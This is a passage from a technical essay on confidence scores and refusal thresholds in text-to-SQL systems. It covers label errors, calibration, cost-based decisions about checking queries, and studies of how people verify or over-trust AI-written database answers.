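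*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) analyses a wider range of label errors and shows that some push the actual error rate above the guaranteed one. Text-to-SQL label errors can have this effect because they aren't random. A wrong query gets a favourable label when it happens to match the reference on one database, or when the model and the annotator misread the schema in the same way. Agreement also tends to miss these errors.

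### The same fault in calibrated numbers

A confidence number comes with no formal guarantee about the error rate, but it also depends on labels that can be wrong. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fit the number to labels that usually come from comparing results on one database. For example, the two-judge confidence in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* has a low calibration error, but this shows only that it predicts a match with BIRD's reference query, which isn't always the same as a correct answer.

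A test that uses the same kind of labels can't reveal the problem. Suppose the labels mark 90% of a group of queries as correct, but experts would accept only 80%. If the system shows a confidence of 0.90, its measured calibration error for the group is zero. A company that follows Chow's rule with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer accepts these queries. It scores an average of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.0 per question, while refusing would have scored 0.

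The commercial audit had a similar problem, since measured accuracy rose by almost ten points when a rebuilt model regraded the same answers. Recalibration can't fix this kind of error, because the new fit would use the same labels. Both designs need a sample that people have checked against the question.

### How a company could label its own sample

Liu and colleagues' expert audit is a good model for this, with some changes for a company's own data:

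1. Draw questions at random from the system's log, including questions that it refused. Picking only interesting or difficult ones would break exchangeability.
2. Save the query that the system wrote for each question, even if the user never saw it.
3. Give two people the question, the schema and the query, without the confidence score. Ask them to run the query and investigate the data where necessary.
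4. Let them choose among four verdicts: right, wrong, ambiguous question or impossible to judge. Decide beforehand how the ambiguous cases will count.
5. Have a third person settle disagreements.

At least one of the two should know how the company maintains its data. Two outside SQL experts could both accept the answer 2 in the site-count example because the query is a reasonable reading of the schema, and their agreement would only make the wrong label look reliable.

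AI can make checking the labels faster. Jin and colleagues built an agent that runs its own test queries and writes a report on each suspected error. On BIRD, it cost $0.44 per question, and people confirmed 83% of the errors it flagged. On Spider 2.0-Snow, it cost $1.11 per question, and people confirmed 89%. It also found 86% of the BIRD errors that an earlier team of experts had reported. The agent used OpenAI's 2025 model o3, so a current model would probably do better.

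A person still needs to review the agent's flags. In Liu and colleagues' audit, people confirmed faults in 91% of the references that the AI flagged firmly in two separate reviews, but in only 28% of those it flagged tentatively both times. A company could check the firm flags quickly and spend more time on the tentative ones. It should also check some queries that the AI accepted.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. With 300 labelled questions and a marginal limit of 10%, the threshold formula allows 29 wrong answers. Chance in the sample would usually move the true risk no more than about 3.5 percentage points from the limit, or about 2 points with 1,000 labels.

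The same sample can serve both designs, but the company should split it. It can fit the calibrated confidence on one part and use the other to set the refusal threshold and test whether the displayed numbers are accurate. Using the same questions for both would break the guarantee, because the confidence would already be fitted to the labels that set the threshold.

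## What users do with a refusal or a number

A person who receives a query with a confidence number can run it, check it first or drop it. The choice depends on p, the probability that the query is correct, and on two costs. A check costs k, and an error that nobody notices costs L. Running the query unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If a check always finds and repairs an error, checking costs only k, so it is worthwhile when

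(1 − p) × L > k, or equivalently p < 1 − k/L.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes of an analyst's time. A sales manager wants a rough figure for a team meeting, and a wrong one would cost 20 minutes. A controller is closing the quarter, and a wrong figure would cost 100 minutes of corrections. The manager should have queries checked if their confidence is below 0.5, and the controller if it is below 0.9. These are the total costs in minutes for the 100 invented queries used earlier, with confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.30:

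| What gets checked | Checks | Errors left | Manager's cost | Controller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 26 | 520 | 2,600 |
| Queries below 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 440 | 1,400 |
| Queries below 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 640 | 800 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the system refuses every query below a fixed confidence threshold, and an analyst spends the same 10 minutes on each refused question. Without confidence numbers, the manager would lose 520 minutes by running every query unchecked, and the controller would lose 1,000 by having every query checked. A threshold of 0.9 suits the controller but raises the manager's loss to 640 minutes, while one of 0.5 suits the manager but raises the controller's to 1,400.

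Dropping the query is best when going without the figure would lose less time than either running the query or checking it. If the manager would lose only 5 minutes without the figure, a query with a confidence of 0.30 isn't worth pursuing, because running it would lose 14 minutes on average and checking it would take 10.

Some users have nobody to check a query, so they can only run it or drop it. If they would lose D by going without the figure, they should run the query when p is at least 1 − D/L. This is Chow's rule with losses in place of points.

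### How well analysts check

The calculation assumes that a check always works. Studies of people who know SQL suggest that it often doesn't.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 data professionals and graduate students 12 questions from BIRD, with hints about the right columns. Ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL and the user could read, edit and rerun it. The other ten wrote the SQL themselves. The tool's users took 31% less time per question, but only 46% of their answers were correct, compared with 64% for the other group. With so few participants, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance, and part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out.

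The tool rejected queries that would not run, so users saw only queries that could. Of their 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, and got 39 instead of 21.

Users' own sense of success was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of four people who worked with the tool. When these users made a positive remark during a task, such as "looks good", their final answer was right 57% of the time. Their confusion was more informative. They got the right answer in only 31% of the tasks where they voiced confusion, compared with 67% of the others.

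These results complicate the case against refusal. An analyst who gets a refusal without a draft has to write the query by hand, which took an average of 10.5 minutes in this study, compared with 7 minutes with the tool. But analysts who write their own queries may be less likely to accept a plausible mistake. The two groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.2 by hand and 4.6 with the tool.

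Much of the work of checking a query is understanding it. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, half of them beginners, tried to correct difficult queries that they knew were wrong. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what the question and the query meant, compared with 1.3 minutes on repairs and 1.3 on verifying them. Most traced the query clause by clause and ran it to see whether the result looked right. Only three compared individual rows with what the question required.

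Participants could use ChatGPT on most tasks. They finished 32 of 43 attempts with it, and 23 of those were correct. GPT-5.4, the model most of them used, repaired the same queries correctly in 90% to 100% of trials when the researchers prompted it directly. One possible reason is that participants often gave the model too little information. In 33 of the 60 prompts that contained SQL, they included neither the question the query was supposed to answer nor the schema. Some left these out deliberately because they wanted help without being given the solution. A product could avoid the problem by automatically sending the question, schema and query to a judge.

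Special interfaces for checking have not helped much either. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), the extended version of a 2023 study by Ning and colleagues, had 26 people repair wrong queries that older models had written for Spider. Nine were novices, ten had some SQL knowledge and seven were experienced. Each person worked for 45 minutes and met all four ways of making repairs:

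| Help provided | Queries repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| None, direct editing only | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% |
| Diagram of the query | 60% |
| Chat with the system | 53% |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Difficulty mattered more, with users repairing 73% of easy queries and 30% of hard ones. Novices usually used the explanations and diagrams, while experienced users often ignored them. Since every query was wrong, the study measured how well people repair errors, not whether they notice them, which they would also have to do in everyday use.

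If a check repairs only a share d of wrong queries, it is worthwhile when p < 1 − k/(d × L). If a 10-minute check repairs 56% of wrong queries, the study's average, the controller's threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.82 and the manager's from 0.5 to 0.11. The manager is then better off running all 100 queries unchecked or, if the risk is too high, dropping the doubtful ones. However, successful repairs in the study took about two minutes, and a check that quick would be worthwhile much more often.

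### People who can't read the query

Business users rarely have a reliable way to check an answer. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience in programming or data science. The test used a table of sales data, not SQL. An AI wrote and ran the analysis, and participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants best at finding flaws earned a bonus.

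Participants caught no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, most participants didn't notice that an analysis of peaks in sales ignored holidays.

Clearer presentation helped people notice simple flaws. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original text, compared with eight of nine in a second survey that set out the method in separate steps. When the page also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed. A text-to-SQL product could list the period, the filters and how it counted, without adding technical alternatives that a manager can't judge.

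Pointing to a specific fault works better still. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated statements about visits to a shopping website on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). This study didn't involve SQL either. Four of the ten statements were wrong:

| What people saw with the statement | Average rating, correct statements | Average rating, wrong statements |
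|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps of the analysis, with any inconsistency in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. The red marks made the errors obvious, but the researchers knew where to put them because they had planted the errors. A real system would have to find the errors first. The result supports telling users about an error that a check has found, such as a missing date filter, instead of only lowering the confidence number. It doesn't show that people can find errors by reading the steps.

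A confidence number mostly helps a manager decide when to ask a colleague. When the system refuses a query, it makes that decision for the manager, which helps if a colleague is available and the threshold for refusing suits the task.

### What a displayed number changes

None of the studies of confidence numbers cited here involved SQL. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment in which 72 people used census data to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, they chose between their own answer and a model's prediction. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

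People who saw the confidence number relied on the model more when it was above 80%, but their reliance varied little at lower levels. Their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the number. The model was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for people working alone, and people were no more accurate than the model even when its confidence was low. A low number helps only if the user has a better source, such as an analyst or knowledge of the data that the model lacks.

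In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles. The AI's suggested answers were right 60% of the time. People who also saw the AI's probabilities got 60.5% right and were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the suggestion. Those shown probabilities rejected about a quarter of the AI's correct answers and corrected only 37.5% of its wrong ones.

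From the existing responses, the researchers then calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, with most of the gain coming from keeping more of the AI's correct answers. The rule was not tested in a separate trial, but the result suggests that people lose some of the benefit of a confidence number by applying it inconsistently.

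Showing numbers worked less well in a second test, in which 80 people answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance exam. People who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, less than the AI alone, while those who read an AI-written explanation got 72.5%. Unlike a probability, which didn't indicate what might be wrong, an explanation gave people an argument they could assess. The equivalent for a database query would be a confidence number with a short description of the filters and definitions used.

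Confidence numbers that are too low also do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), understated confidence led people to reject correct advice, so the AI improved their accuracy less. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence made clinicians slower and less likely to agree with the AI, and their performance fell slightly.

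A system's track record may persuade users more than a stated confidence number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence changed what people believed about it, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. A product could show how many recent answers with the same confidence rating were right, if someone has checked them.

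### Software agents and auditors

A software agent can apply the threshold 1 − k/L exactly, so it can make the best use of calibrated confidence numbers but is also the most exposed to bad ones. Suppose an agent acts for the controller and receives the inflated numbers from the earlier example, in which the middle group has a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.75. The agent runs that whole group unchecked, and the total time rises from 800 to 1,400 minutes. A person might notice that a sales figure is ten times too large, but an agent that reorders stock will act on it unless a programmer has added a separate limit.

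An auditor works after the fact and can use the confidence numbers to estimate errors and choose which answers to check. If confidence is calibrated, the expected number of errors in a set of answers is the sum of 1 − p, where p is the confidence in each answer. For the 100 example queries, that is 2 + 10 + 14 = 26. If the auditor has time for 20 checks, a random sample would contain about 5 errors, while the 20 queries with the lowest confidence would contain 14.

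The auditor should still check some high-confidence answers, because they are likely to include errors that a model repeats every time, such as the count of sites. Those checks also test whether the confidence numbers are calibrated. The company must therefore store each query with its original confidence number, including queries the system refused to show.

### Over-trust in answers that pass

A user who knows that the system refuses doubtful queries may stop checking the ones it answers. If the controller used to have every query checked, no errors remained. If the controller now trusts all 80 answers shown by a system with a refusal threshold of 0.5, 12 errors go undetected.

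A filter can let through errors that its own checks have flagged. Venkat and Anjali planted wrong aggregates in correct answers. The judge model in their commercial score flagged 58 of them, but 11 of those 58 answers would still have appeared without a warning.

Experiments outside text-to-SQL show that refusals change how people work:

- *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people were right 60.4% of the time when they learned that the AI had deferred to them, and 57.4% when they did not. Showing them the AI's own prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.
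- In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding some of an AI's predictions reduced the harm from clinicians following it uncritically, but increased the number of cases they missed. Clinicians with no experience of AI tools did worse, while experienced ones did not.
- *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) told people that the AI gave advice only when it was confident. People with low perceived expertise accepted less of its advice as a result, while the effect ran the other way for those with high perceived expertise.

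If the last result holds for databases, analysts, the people best able to check, would be the ones who become less careful after a filter is installed. The study of clinicians suggests that users may also read a missing result as a sign that nothing is wrong. A dashboard that leaves a doubtful figure blank could have the same effect, so it should state that the system withheld the figure.

### Working around refusals

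Frequent refusals give users a reason to look elsewhere. In the example, a cutoff of 0.9 blocks the queries for 60 of every 100 questions, and 36 of those 60 queries are correct. Virk and Liu note that business staff without access to an analyst resort to improvised analyses, and 18 of the 26 professionals they asked already used tools such as ChatGPT on data daily or weekly. A refused user could export a table and put the same question to a chatbot that has no filter. The company's records would then show a low error rate because they would not include the chatbot's errors.

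Users can also rephrase a question until the system answers, and if the question is unanswerable, that answer will be wrong. If the system answers such questions 5% of the time and the outcomes for different phrasings are independent, a user who tries five phrasings will get at least one answer 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a missing column affects every phrasing. None of the studies in this section measured how often users rephrase questions after a refusal. A company could measure this by counting the refusals in its logs that a user follows with a similar question, and could discourage rephrasing by naming the missing data in the refusal.

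### Asking the user to confirm a paraphrase

A system can restate a doubtful request and ask whether the restatement is right, instead of refusing the request. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) compared the two approaches on commands for a digital assistant, such as calendar requests, which a model turned into small programs. They chose 100 programs in which the model had low confidence. Three crowd workers read a paraphrase of each program and judged whether it matched the original request, and the majority decided.

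| Method | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Refuse below a confidence of 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run the program if people accept the paraphrase | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Translate the accepted paraphrase again and run that | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold prevented 51 wrong programs from running but blocked half of the right ones. Asking people to confirm a paraphrase of the program kept nearly all the right ones, but people also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. One reason is that the model-written paraphrases of two different programs could have the same meaning. Translating the accepted paraphrase again worked best, probably because its wording was cleaner than the user's.

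If a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c, the threshold scores 16 − 16c and the best form of confirmation scores 40 − 28c. Confirmation scores higher when c is below 2, but once c exceeds about 1.4, both scores are negative and refusing all of these low-confidence commands is best. Confirmation therefore suits a calendar entry or a rough sales figure, but not queries where errors have serious consequences.

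Letting people choose from several paraphrases barely helped. In a separate test, crowd workers picked a paraphrase for each of 93 requests, and their choices corrected five of the model's mistakes but introduced four new ones. The workers were judging other people's requests, and users might do better with their own. Still, a product that offers several readings of a question should word them so that the difference is clear.

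### Queries that change data or cost a lot to run

A query that only reads data can be checked after it runs, as long as nobody has used the result yet, but a wrong query that updates or deletes records does damage immediately. If restoring the data would take 1,000 minutes, the rule requires a confidence of at least 0.99 to skip a 10-minute check, and none of the 100 example queries reaches that. Checking them all takes 1,000 minutes, while trusting the 40 with the highest confidence and checking the other 60 takes 2,600, because two of the 40 are wrong.

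Few companies could verify a confidence of 0.99. Among 300 labelled queries, 99% accuracy means three errors and 98% means six, a difference that could easily be chance. For queries that need this much confidence, a person's approval is safer than any threshold.

The approval step can work without requiring the user to read SQL. Suppose someone asks to delete a customer's orders from 2023, and the query omits the year. Before running the query, the system can count the rows that match its condition and show "This will delete 140 orders, from 2019 to 2026". The user can see the mistake from the dates.

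Some warnings measure agreement by running each sampled query and comparing the results, which can be expensive. Entezari Maleki and colleagues point out that this may be impractical on a large company database. The system can instead compare the text of the queries or the tables and columns they use. If an error would force the company to run an expensive query again, L should also include the cost of the second run, which makes a check beforehand more worthwhile.

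An early refusal can save money that a confidence number can't, because the number arrives with the final answer, after the company has paid for the queries. In tests of the hospital-records agent that Sentinel monitors, Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 3.35 steps when it invented an answer to an unanswerable question, compared with 2.12 when it correctly refused.
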